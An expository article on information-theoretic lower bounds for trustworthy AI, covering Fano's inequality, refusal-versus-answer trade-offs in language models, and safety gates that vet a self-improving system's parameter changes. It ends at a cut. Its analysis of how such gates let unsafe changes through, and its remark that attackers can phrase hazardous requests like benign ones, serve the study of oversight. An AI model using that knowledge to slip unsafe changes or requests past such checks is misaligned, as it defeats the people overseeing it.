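# Information-theoretic limits on trustworthy AI systems

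## What a proved limit says and how it is derived

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study communication lines, and its best-known result gives the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably, whatever equipment is at either end. Researchers have since applied the same tools to statistics and machine learning. Training data contain information about the world, a trained model contains information about its training data, and a safety filter has to judge a request from the words it receives. In each case, researchers can ask how well any system could do with the information it receives, and sometimes they can prove the answer.

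Such a theorem is a lower bound. It proves that no system meeting the stated assumptions can have less error, leakage or resource use than a given amount. If a lower bound covers a failure in an AI system, a better training method cannot remove that failure. Removing it requires changing something the proof assumed, for instance by supplying more data or letting the system decline to answer. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call these results "algorithm-independent" and stress their use as benchmarks, because a method can improve by at most its distance from the limit.

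### Quantities and the parts of a limit

To prove anything about a property like safety, researchers must first define it as a number. For reliability, they usually use the probability of a wrong answer when questions come from a stated source. They often count abstention (answering "I don't know") separately, because a system that abstains has not asserted anything false.

Privacy is defined against an attacker, such as someone who inspects a trained model and must decide whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. This task is called membership inference. The attacker can err by claiming that an absent record was present or by missing one that was there, and privacy is good when no attacker can keep both error rates low. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses this setup to study a standard method of training with added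 noise, with one observer trying to tell two possible datasets apart and two error rates. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's record barely changes the distribution of the output, which limits the success of every such attacker.

Safety is also measured by rates. For a filter, these are the share of unsafe outputs it lets through and the share of harmless outputs it blocks. For a system that acts in the world, the measure may be the probability that it ever reaches a state its designers ruled out. Verifiability is measured by the performance of the verifier, not the system it inspects. The measures are how often the verifier certifies a bad system, how often it rejects a good one, and how many queries or how much computing time it needs. A sound verifier never certifies a system that lacks the required property.

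A limit consists of an abstract model, assumptions, a claim and a bound. For example, suppose a hospital gives each patient one of 1,024 codes at random, and an assistant program may keep only four bits of notes about a patient's code, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Later the program must state the code. The abstract model is the chain from code to notes to guess. The assumptions are that all codes are equally likely and that nothing else about the code reaches the program. The claim covers every rule for writing and reading the notes, however long the rule takes to compute. The bound is a minimum error rate, which can be derived with the proof patterns below. If the hospital assigns codes alphabetically or the program can query the hospital's database, an assumption fails, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the program.

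Scarlett and Cevher distinguish worst-case (minimax) from average-case (Bayesian) limits on "every system". A worst-case limit means that each system does badly in some situation, which may be rare and may differ between systems. An average-case limit holds for a stated mixture of situations, so it is more relevant to everyday performance if that mixture resembles everyday use.

### Too little information, too little computation, no algorithm

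Some limits are information limits, meaning that the data do not contain the answer, so more computing power does not help. Encryption provides an example. If the sender combines a message with a truly random key of the same length and never reuses the key, the intercepted text is equally likely under every message of that length. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about the content.

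Ordinary encryption uses a short key for a long message. The intercepted text usually determines the message, because an eavesdropper could in principle try every key and keep the one that yields sensible prose. With a 128-bit key, this takes around 10^38 attempts. This computational limit is weaker than an information-theoretic one because faster methods might erode it, and because most proofs of computational limits rely on an unproved assumption, such as that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

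Undecidability is a different obstacle. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This holds even with unlimited time and memory, and even though the code and input contain all the relevant information. It may still be easy to tell whether a particular program stops.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty results from control theory, logic, voting theory, moral philosophy and machine learning. They sort them by mechanism into five groups, of which indistinguishability, intractability and deduction correspond roughly to the obstacles just described. The other two are induction, where too many hypotheses fit a finite body of evidence, and trade-offs, where several desirable properties cannot hold together. The list includes both Turing's theorem and Goodhart's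 law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, which they mark as unproven. They also warn that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that restrict their use.

### The basic measures, with two coins

Two coins can illustrate most of the measures used in information-theoretic limits. One is fair, and the other lands heads 70% of the time. Someone picks a coin, flips it once and shows the result.

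Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same observation. For the coins, heads has probability 0.7 under one and 0.5 under the other, so TV is 0.2.

A test's true positive rate is the share it flags of the cases it should flag, and its false positive rate is the share it flags of the cases it should not. An observer who calls the coin biased whenever it shows heads has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 50%. The gap is again 0.2, because TV equals the largest gap that any test can achieve.

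KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two probability distributions, taken under the first. From the biased coin to the fair one, it is 0.7 × log2(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log2(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits. In the other direction it is about 0.13, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an outcome that is possible under the first distribution is impossible under the second. KL divergence is useful because it adds up over independent observations, so a hundred flips give a hundred times the divergence of one flip, whereas TV has no such simple rule.

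Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity reveals about another. If the two coins are equally likely to be chosen, the coin's identity is one bit of information, and a single flip reveals about 0.03 bits of it. Duchi's *Lecture Notes on Statistics and Information Theory* defines it in general as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

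The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3. If an image classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 between two images that are 0.1 apart on some scale of distance, its constant is at least 0.5/0.1 = 5. Requiring a smaller constant rules out drops that steep, which protects against small malicious edits but also prevents the classifier from separating nearby images that belong in different classes.

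### Two situations that look alike

The oldest pattern of proof has only a few steps and starts from two situations that produce similar observations but call for different behaviour.

1. Write P for the distribution of everything the system observes in one situation and Q for the same in the other.
2. Whatever the system does internally, its decisions amount to a set A of observations on which it answers "P"; on all others it answers "Q".
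3. It errs under P with probability 1 − P(A) and under Q with probability Q(A). The sum is 1 − (P(A) − Q(A)).
4. The difference P(A) − Q(A) can never exceed TV, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV.

If the two situations are equally likely, the average error rate is half the sum, so it is at least (1 − TV)/2. For the coins, where TV = 0.2, this is 40%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The bound is still useful when the situations are not equally likely. The larger of two error rates is at least their average, so every system has an error rate of 40% or more in at least one of the two situations. Adding randomness to the system does not lower the bound. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives the same identity for rules that answer with a probability instead of a firm choice.

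This bound has a matching construction, meaning a method that achieves it. The observer divides the probability of the observation under P by its probability under Q and answers "P" when this likelihood ratio exceeds 1. In the coin example, the observer answers "biased" after heads and "fair" after tails, and is wrong exactly 40% of the time.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma extends the point to cases where one error matters more than the other. Among all tests that keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit, a test that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold has the highest true positive rate, though it sometimes has to break ties at random to reach the limit exactly. It follows that some error is unavoidable unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common, as the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes. Proving a strong limit therefore involves finding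 two situations whose distributions of observations are close in total variation.

The lemma applies to questions of trust that seem unrelated. *TANGO* (2026) applies it to watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in generated text, and shows that a simple count of matches is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio test under three approximations and one setting of its scheme. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, under idealised asymptotic conditions, the same likelihood ratio is optimal both for detecting machine-written text and for deciding whether a text was in the training data. Real detectors and attackers have to approximate the ratio, because at least one of the two distributions is unknown.

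How much work a proof takes depends on the direction of the bound. A proof that a detector must make errors has to cover every possible test, which it can do by analyzing the optimal one, whereas a proof that a model must leak needs only one attack with known error rates, since a better attack could only reveal more. This is why *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* can recall the optimal test and then use a deliberately suboptimal one.

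More observations make the two distributions easier to tell apart, and the same argument gives a minimum for how many are needed. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a change to a model has raised its average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In Duchi's version of the argument, if the two averages differ by Δ and the standard deviation is σ, the two error rates sum to at least one half for any number of observations up to σ²/Δ². Here that number is 100, so after 100 scores the average of the two error rates is still at least 25%. The exact formula for normal distributions puts it at about 31%, and reducing it to 1% takes roughly 2,200 scores. Halving the difference between the averages quadruples both numbers of scores.

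### Limited information flow

Many tasks have more than two possible answers, and for these it helps to measure how many bits of information about the right answer reach the output. The first tool is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the system's guess G depends on the right answer V only through the data Y, then the mutual information between V and G is at most that between V and Y. This holds whether the system is a lookup table or a very large neural network. A system that searches the web while it answers can get information about V from outside the original data, so Y must then include the search results.

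Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate when the data contain too little information to determine the answer. Let V be one of M equally likely answers, so its initial uncertainty is log2 M bits, and suppose the data reveal I bits about V.

1. By the data-processing inequality, the guess also reveals at most I bits. At least log2 M − I bits of uncertainty remain for somebody who sees the guess.
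2. That person could resolve the remainder in stages, asking first whether the guess is right. This question is worth at most one bit.
3. If the guess is wrong, which happens with the error probability, finding the true answer among the rest takes at most log2 M further bits on average.
4. So log2 M − I is at most 1 + (error probability) × log2 M. Rearranged, the error probability is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log2 M.

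The hospital example has 1,024 codes, so there are 10 bits of uncertainty, and the notes carry at most 4 bits. The error is therefore at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50%.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on the data a task requires. If observations are independent given the true answer, the information they carry together is at most the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose each observation provides at most 0.03 bits, as one flip of the coins does. By Fano's inequality, identifying one of 1,024 answers with an error probability of at most 10% requires at least 8 bits, and so at least 267 observations.

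Most real tasks do not require choosing from a list of M answers. A model may have to estimate a set of continuous quantities and need only come close. Scarlett and Cevher describe how to apply Fano's inequality to such tasks. The prover picks a finite set of cases from the full problem, far enough apart that a good estimate would identify the true one, and then applies the inequality to the identification. Their running example is a vector of p numbers, at most one of which is nonzero. The chosen cases have either +ε or −ε in a single position, which gives 2p cases, each at least √2 × ε from the others. An estimate within half that distance of the truth identifies the right case, so if identification is impossible, such accuracy is impossible too. They call choosing the cases "somewhat of an art". Identification is harder when there are more cases or when the cases are closer together, but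 if they are too close, the proof only rules out more accuracy than the task needs.

### Counting and compression

A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states. However the system fills that memory, it cannot later distinguish two inputs that led to the same state, so it must treat them alike (or choose at random with the same probabilities). If a task has more than 2^b cases that each need a different answer, at least two of them must share a state, and the system will get at least one of those wrong.

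For the hospital, this bound is much stricter than Fano's inequality. Four bits of notes have 16 states. A deterministic program gives one code for each state, so it can be right for at most 16 of the 1,024 codes. Its success rate is at most 1.6%, and its error rate is at least 98.4%. Randomness does not help, because a randomised program is a mixture of deterministic programs that each have the same limit.

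Two correct proofs give 50% and 98.4% for the same program because Fano's inequality uses only the number of bits, while the counting argument also uses the fact that the notes have just 16 possible values. Consider a source that names the right code half the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random. The mutual information between its output and the true code is almost exactly 4 bits, and its error rate is 50%, so no proof that uses only the bit count can give more than 50%. Scarlett and Cevher list a related weakness of Fano's inequality. In many problems it shows that a small error requires a certain amount of data, while stronger theorems show that almost every attempt fails with appreciably less than that amount.

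Compression arguments refine the counting for cases that are not equally likely. Entropy, the average of log2(1/p) over outcomes with probabilities p, measures the initial uncertainty of a quantity in bits. Duchi proves that any code that can be decoded without ambiguity has an average length of at least the entropy, and that some such code comes within one bit of it. For example, four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have an average length of exactly 1.75 bits, so no such code can be shorter on average.

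To turn this into a limit on a learning system, one assumes that the system performs better than the limit allows and uses it to build an impossible code. Suppose the system studies a list of random facts. A sender transmits the final state of its memory and a list of corrections for the facts it gets wrong, and a receiver who runs the same system reconstructs the original facts. On average, the message cannot be shorter than the entropy of the facts. If the memory is small, the list of corrections must therefore be long, which sets a minimum number of errors.

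### Tight bounds and vacuous ones

A lower bound alone doesn't show whether a task is exactly that hard or harder. A matching construction, meaning a method that reaches or nearly reaches the bound, can settle this. Duchi uses the game of twenty questions, in which one player picks an item at random and the other has to find it by asking yes/no questions. With 1,024 items, Fano's inequality shows that a player who wants to be certain needs at least 9 questions. Halving the remaining items each time takes 10, so no strategy that guarantees the answer can save more than one question.

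Often the lower and upper bounds match only in their rate of growth. Scarlett and Cevher consider finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve when each measurement of its height and slope has random noise of variance σ². For small enough δ, every method needs at least σ² × ln 2/(40δ) measurements to get within δ of the minimum value. Stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods behind most neural network training, needs at most a constant times σ²/δ. So halving δ roughly doubles the number of measurements needed, even with the best method. But the lower bound is weak as an absolute number. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01 it is about 1.7, which only rules out succeeding with a single measurement.

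A bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. The short form of Fano's inequality is vacuous when there are only two possible answers, because its lower bound on the error rate, 1 − (I + 1)/1, is never above zero, and every error rate is at least zero. The longer form, which keeps the exact uncertainty about whether the guess is right, still works. Pinsker's inequality, a common way to convert KL divergence to total variation (TV), has a similar problem. It bounds TV by the square root of half the KL divergence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When the divergence is above 2 nats, this bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible TV.

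For a hundred flips of the two coins, the KL divergence is about 8.2 nats, and the choice of inequality matters a lot. Pinsker's inequality is useless here, but the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which Duchi also proves, never becomes vacuous as long as the divergence is finite. It guarantees an average error of at least 0.006%. The best test actually errs about 2% of the time, around 300 times the guaranteed minimum, so the minimum is a poor forecast of the error.

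A limit that is close to attainable can be used to assess existing systems. Boddeti's *Towards a Science of Trustworthy AI* reports such a comparison for image models that predict whether a face has high cheekbones while keeping their output independent of age and sex. Most of the more than 1,000 supervised models were far from the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so most of their shortfall was not due to a fundamental limit. Boddeti helped build the estimator that produced the trade-off curve, and the measured distances are only as accurate as that estimate.

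## Accepting the safe and rejecting the unsafe

Many safety mechanisms accept some things and reject others. For example, a language model answers or refuses a request, and a review process approves or blocks a change to a system. To be both useful and protective, a mechanism must accept many good cases while rejecting nearly all the bad ones. The argument from two similar situations limits how well it can do both. If benign and hazardous requests produce observations with total variation distance TV, then the share of benign requests that a system answers plus the share of hazardous requests that it refuses is at most 1 + TV.

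### The limit for a single request

In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead derive a limit in terms of odds. Let R be the probability that a model answers a benign request and S the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. They assume the model turns the request into an internal state, such as the activity of a neural network's hidden layers, and that its response depends only on that state. Let a be the largest factor by which any state is more common for benign requests than for hazardous ones, and let b be the largest factor in the other direction.

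1. If a state leads the model to answer, it does so whichever kind of request produced the state. No state is more than a times as common for benign requests, so the model answers benign requests at most a times as often as hazardous ones. In symbols, R ≤ a(1 − S).
2. The same reasoning for refusals gives S ≤ b(1 − R).
3. Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives R/(1 − R) × S/(1 − S) ≤ ab.
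4. Taking natural logarithms gives logit(R) + logit(S) ≤ K, where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)) is the logarithm of the odds and K = ln a + ln b.

K measures how well the internal state separates benign requests from hazardous ones. Suppose K = 6 and the model answers 95% of benign requests. Then logit(R) is 2.94, so logit(S) is at most 3.06 and S is at most about 0.955. The model therefore answers at least about one in 22 hazardous requests. If it answers 99% of benign requests, S is at most about 0.80, and the model answers at least about one in five hazardous requests.

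A model can reach this bound. Suppose there are only two internal states, and 20 in 21 benign requests produce the first while 20 in 21 hazardous requests produce the second. Then a = b = 20 and K is 5.99. A model that answers in the first state and refuses in the second has R = S = 95.2%, which exactly equals the bound. Yi and colleagues prove that a model can reach the bound only if every state that leads to an answer has the highest possible ratio and every state that leads to a refusal has the lowest.

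Most models will not separate the two kinds of request so cleanly. Suppose a third state means "unclear", and both kinds of request produce it 79% of the time. Benign requests produce the "looks benign" state 20% of the time and the "looks hazardous" state 1% of the time, while hazardous requests produce them 1% and 20% of the time. The largest ratios are still 20. K depends only on these ratios, however rare the states that produce them, so it is unchanged and the inequality still permits 95.2% on both measures. But TV is only 0.19, so R + S cannot exceed 1.19, and the best balanced result is 59.5% on both.

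### Refusal data and repeated distillation

Yi and colleagues also compare a related equation with data. The equation comes from *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which models answering and refusing as two states of a physical system, with probabilities that depend on their energies. In this model, logit(R) + logit(S) is constant, and a separate parameter sets the overall inclination to answer. Researchers can test the equation by checking whether the sum stays the same when a developer makes a fixed model more or less willing to refuse. A single measurement cannot contradict it, because any pair of R and S has some sum.

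To check this, Yi and colleagues read points off the published graphs of two earlier experiments. One used Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, trained to produce a special refusal marker. The model refuses when the marker's probability exceeds a threshold, so moving the threshold changes how often it refuses without retraining. As R rose from 37% to 92% across twelve thresholds, S fell from 98% to 71%, while the sum stayed between 3.21 and 3.77, with a mean of 3.47. If R and S were equal, a sum of 3.47 would put both at 85%.

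The other experiment varied the threshold of RESPECT, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for conversations about informed consent. Its designers tested it with 36 legitimate questions and 100 attacks. The sums averaged 4.23 but ranged from 3.37 to 5.24, so the product of the odds varied by a factor of 6.5. The equation therefore describes this experiment only roughly, though it describes the first well. Yi and colleagues left out a twentieth point, at which the system refused every attack, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

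Testing the inequality would require measuring K from the internal states, which neither experiment does. If we ignore sampling error, the sums imply only that K is at least 3.8 in the first experiment and 5.2 in the second.

The physical model also yields predictions for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Yi and colleagues consider a chain of progressively smaller models, each teaching the next. Every student starts with a weaker version of its teacher's behaviour, and imitation then restores part of what was lost. If the loss per generation exceeds a critical share, which depends on the strength of imitation but is always below one half, the chain ends with models that answer half of benign requests and half of hazardous ones. Below the critical share, the result depends on the original teacher. If it answers most benign requests and refuses most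 hazardous ones, later students keep some ability to tell the two apart. If it answers most requests of both kinds, later students lose that ability and continue to answer most requests.

Du and colleagues had studied weak imitation under a different assumption about the students. When students start with a strong inclination to answer or to refuse, discrimination survives under a range of conditions only if the original teacher was good enough at it. Both papers present these results as predictions for experiments on real chains of models.

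### Whether the bound is universal

Yi and colleagues call their inequality universal because it does not depend on the form of the model. It holds for every model that fits the description, but it excludes nothing when K is infinite, which happens whenever some internal state occurs for only one class of request. In the three-state example, suppose one hazardous request in 10,000 produces a fourth state that no benign request produces. K rises from 6 to infinity, although the best possible R + S rises by at most 0.0001 and the bound based on TV barely changes.

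Real language models probably have such states, because different texts usually produce different activations and some texts are hazardous no matter who sends them. Other texts are ambiguous. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in identical words, and no processing of those words can tell the two people apart. This is an information limit, but K does not reflect it once a single unambiguous request exists.

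K can be infinite even when every state occurs for both classes. Suppose the model reduces each request to one score, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for hazardous requests and on 2 for benign ones. Every score is possible for both, but the evidence for "benign" grows without limit as the score rises. This alternative fits the Llama data about as well as the constant sum does. The distance between the two normal distributions, calculated from each of the twelve points, averages about 2.0 with a spread of 6%, compared with 5% for the sum of the logits. The data therefore don't determine whether K is finite.

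K also depends on who makes the hazardous requests, because its definition uses how often each internal state occurs among them. Attackers who learn to phrase such requests like benign ones can therefore lower K without any change to the model.

### Many decisions under one risk budget

A small error rate per decision may still be too high when a system makes many decisions and each mistake can do lasting damage. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, each of which a gate accepts or rejects. The gate's false positive rate is the share of unsafe changes it accepts, and its true positive rate is the share of safe ones it accepts.

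Scrivens requires the false positive rates of all steps to add up to a finite total, the risk budget, which leaves a positive chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. A constant rate of 1% would fail, because the gate would eventually accept one of an endless series of unsafe proposals. Scrivens also requires the true positive rates to add up to infinity, so that the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes.

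Step 1 of the derivation above shows why these goals conflict. Replacing "answer" with "accept" gives true positive rate ≤ a × false positive rate. If no observation favours "safe" by more than a factor of 20 (a = 20), a gate with a total risk budget of 1 accepts at most 20 safe changes on average, even if it runs forever.

For normally distributed scores, the factor has no upper limit, and a stricter gate yields more true positives per false positive. Scrivens therefore needs a bound that doesn't require the likelihood ratio to have a maximum. L denotes an observation's likelihood ratio, with safe changes in the numerator.

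1. The true positive rate is the total probability of the accepted observations under safe changes. This equals the sum of L times their probability under unsafe changes.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √M × √(false positive rate), where M is the average of L² under unsafe changes.
3. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, M = e ≈ 2.72. A false positive rate of one in a million therefore allows a true positive rate of at most 0.16%.

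Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy-Schwarz, allows powers other than the square root. It gives the bound true positive rate ≤ C × (false positive rate)^β, where β is below 1 and C depends on how far the two distributions differ. At separation 1, Scrivens's choice of power gives β = 2/3 and C = e, which lowers the limit in the example to 0.027%.

If the false positive rate at step n shrinks like 1/n², its sum over all steps is finite. The true positive rate is then at most a constant times 1/n^(4/3), so its sum, which is the expected number of accepted safe changes, is also finite. The same argument works for any schedule 1/n^p with p above 1, provided that a suitable power of L has a finite average.

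### Where the 87 comes from

A second theorem gives an exact upper limit for a fixed number of steps. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best gate at each step compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Scrivens shows that the gate should also spread its risk evenly across the steps. As the false positive rate rises, each increase adds fewer true positives, so moving risk from a lenient step to a strict one gains more true positives than it loses.

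One example has a million steps and a total risk budget of 1. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones.

1. An even spread allows a false positive rate of one in a million at each step.
2. A normal score exceeds its mean by more than 4.753 standard deviations one time in a million, so the gate accepts scores above 4.753.
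3. A safe change has to score 3.753 standard deviations above its own mean, which happens with probability 0.0000872.
4. Over a million steps, that makes 87.2 acceptances.

The Hölder bound gives 272 for the same case. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The 500,000 comes from assuming that the verifier accepts half of all safe proposals, which the theorem does not establish.

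Both figures are acceptances per million safe proposals, while the budget is for mistakes per million unsafe ones. If 19% of a million proposals are safe, roughly the share in one of Scrivens's simulations, the expected numbers fall to about 17 good acceptances and 0.8 bad ones. An accepted change counts as good in this calculation if it is safe, even if it improves nothing.

The ceiling depends heavily on the separation between the two distributions, in standard deviations. Repeating the calculation with other values gives:

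| Separation | Most safe changes a gate can accept in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4.75 | 500,000 |

A classifier would therefore match the assumed verifier at a separation of 4.75. In the companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in simulations of a jointed arm, a swimmer and a runner. At those values a classifier is nearly useless under such a small budget. But the separation depends on what the gate observes, and it could be much larger if the gate observed the modified controller in a long simulation.

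Scrivens also ran eighteen classifier gates on a small controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and all failed his two conditions. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because most of the gates ran at a fixed threshold, and any constant false positive rate above zero adds up to infinity. In a test with artificial data at separation 2, for example, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe cases and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for this reason alone. One gate that retrained every 50 steps became stricter, but it rejected everything after step 42.

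### An exception for slowly shrinking risk

The impossibility theorem does not cover every finite budget. Suppose the false positive rate at step n is 1/(n ln² n), starting from n = 2. These rates have a finite sum, but they shrink more slowly than 1/n^p for any p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that in this case Hölder's inequality does not force the true positive rates to have a finite sum, and that the best classifier may meet both conditions.

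For normal distributions, a classifier can meet both conditions at any separation above zero. As the gate becomes stricter, the ratio of true to false positives grows faster than any power of ln n. This more than offsets the ln² n in the denominator, so the true positive rates add up to infinity. The companion paper's claim that no classifier can satisfy both conditions when the distributions overlap is therefore too strong.

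The ceiling for a fixed number of steps still holds under every schedule, and it is more relevant to a real system. With normal distributions at separation 1 and a budget of 1, the ceiling is 9.2 acceptances for a hundred steps, 32.7 for ten thousand and 87.2 for a million. It grows without limit as steps are added, which is why the exception can exist, but at this scale ten times as many steps raise it by only about 60% to 70%.

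### A verifier that certifies a ball

Scrivens's proposed way around the limits starts from parameters that a computationally intensive check has already found safe. For the robot controller, the check simulates a fixed list of journeys and records the margin m, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant L for the robot's path as a function of the parameters. If the new parameters lie within a distance r = m/L of the old ones, the path moves by less than m, so the robot cannot hit anything on those journeys.

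The verifier accepts every change inside this ball and rejects all others. It is sound if m and L are correct, and it needs only one distance calculation per proposal. It can reject many safe changes, and any practical verifier must reject some, since no program can decide safety in every case.

In the companion experiment the margin was 0.326 and the estimated L was 44.6, so the radius was 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposals with no false positives. But Scrivens had chosen random changes small enough to fall inside the ball. Most of the classifiers were tested on changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, about thirty times larger, and at that scale the ball accepts fewer than one in a million. In a direct comparison on 200 such proposals, it accepted none. The advantage of 500,000 to 87 therefore requires a system that moves in very small steps, and the comparison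 counts a tiny change the same as a large one.

The ball shrinks further when L must be proven rather than estimated. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, replacing the estimated L of 8.5 with the provable value of 6,533 reduced the radius from 0.024 to 0.00003.

### The GPT-2 test

To try the method on a language model, Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 124 million parameters. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (here 147,456) and leaves the original ones unchanged. He counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. This criterion measures language quality and has no direct connection to harmful behaviour.

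Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant by moving the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. He tested 50 random changes inside the ball, and all were safe. Of 100 changes outside it, 8 were unsafe. The verifier's true positive rate was 35%.

The guarantee holds only if the estimated Lipschitz constant is large enough, and random probes are a poor way to check this. The constant must bound the slope in the steepest direction. For a roughly linear function of 147,456 parameters, that slope is typically about 384 times the slope in a random direction (384 is the square root of the number of parameters). Even the steepest of a hundred probes would probably fall short by a factor of more than 100, so multiplying it by five would still give too small an estimate.

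The ball may still have been safe, because Scrivens capped its radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector, where the formula m/L gave 97. The cap made the radius about 38 times smaller, which might be enough, although nothing in the method guarantees it. The 50 successes don't show that the ball was safe either. They are consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 6% for random changes, and they give little information about deliberately chosen ones.

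Scrivens also derives a formula for the constants of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so in principle the guarantee doesn't have to rely on estimates. For a network of GPT-2's size, the formula gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps. For a model with seven billion parameters, the radius allows 2.3 steps. He describes computing practical constants at that scale as the key open problem.

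### Whether the escape only removes the overlap

Scrivens presents the result as a difference between two kinds of gate. Under overlap, a classifier with no false positives also has no true positives, whereas the ball verifier has some true positives and no false ones. But the ball test is also a rule that accepts some parameter settings and rejects the rest. If the theorem's assumptions held for the parameters themselves, the ball test's true positive rate would also be zero. The theorem does not apply to the ball test because the ball contains safe settings and no unsafe ones, which violates the overlap assumption.

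The assumption fails for the whole parameter space because Scrivens treats safety as a fixed property of the parameters, so no setting is both safe and unsafe. Overlap appears only when a gate reduces the parameters to coarser features, such as averages and norms, that safe and unsafe settings can share. A gate that reads all the parameters has no such information limit. At least twelve of the eighteen classifiers received all 240 parameters and still made many errors. One deep network classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, then accepted unsafe changes. These failures show that it is hard to learn the boundary of the safe region from examples, which is a different claim from the theorem's.

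Scrivens nearly makes this point in his list of cases the theorem does not cover. One is a system that restricts its updates in advance to an already verified region, and the ball is such a region. In that case, he writes, "a classifier within this restricted space may succeed".

The escape drops the overlap assumption, but it also provides a way to find a region without overlap, which the classifiers lacked. The verifier relies on a known safe starting point, its margin and how fast behaviour can change, though other sources of knowledge work as well. In the companion paper, two of the three gates based on methods from safe reinforcement learning had no false positives once they could run the full simulation. At the larger scale, where the ball accepted no changes, these two gates accepted 37 and 78 in 200 steps. The ball's real advantage over them is that measuring a distance takes thousands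 of times less computation than running the simulation.

That saving lasts only while the system stays inside the ball. To go further, Scrivens's procedure runs the expensive check again at a new point and draws a new ball around it. This worked well on a simulated arm without obstacles, and the margin grew as the controller improved. With obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten balls in a typical run, so progress nearly stopped. In one of five runs, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A sound verifier would have accepted none, so at least one premise of the proof, such as the estimated constant, must have been false in that run.

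What counts as "safe" also depends on the full check. When Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, the balls covered 158 of 200 training steps, and a full check of ten adversarial prompts found no problem in the other 42. When he repeated the run with 50 prompts, the balls covered 151 steps, the check rejected 20 of the other 49, and the final model counted as unsafe.

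## Errors on facts missing from the training data

A language model has to produce statements itself, whereas a gate only judges proposals from elsewhere. The model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Some facts, such as the sum of two numbers, follow a rule that a model can learn. Others, such as people's birthdays, are arbitrary, so a model can't infer the missing ones from those in its training data. For arbitrary facts, researchers have proved minimum error rates that depend mainly on how much the training data leaves out.

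### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a training set contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Ana's, three of Ben's, and one each of Cleo's, Dev's and Eve's. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention from the same source is of a birthday not among these five. Nobody can calculate it exactly from the training set, because it depends on people who do not appear there.

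Alan Turing devised an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once, here three out of ten, or 30%. It works because if we set aside one of the ten mentions at random, the other nine lack that birthday only if it is Cleo's, Dev's or Eve's. The mention therefore has a 30% chance of being new to someone who has seen only the other nine. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that the estimate's error shrinks roughly like 1/√n for n observations, whatever the distribution.

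The estimate is a share of mentions, not of people. Three of the five people (60%) appear only once, but they account for 30% of the mentions.

### Calibration and the Kalai-Vempala theorem

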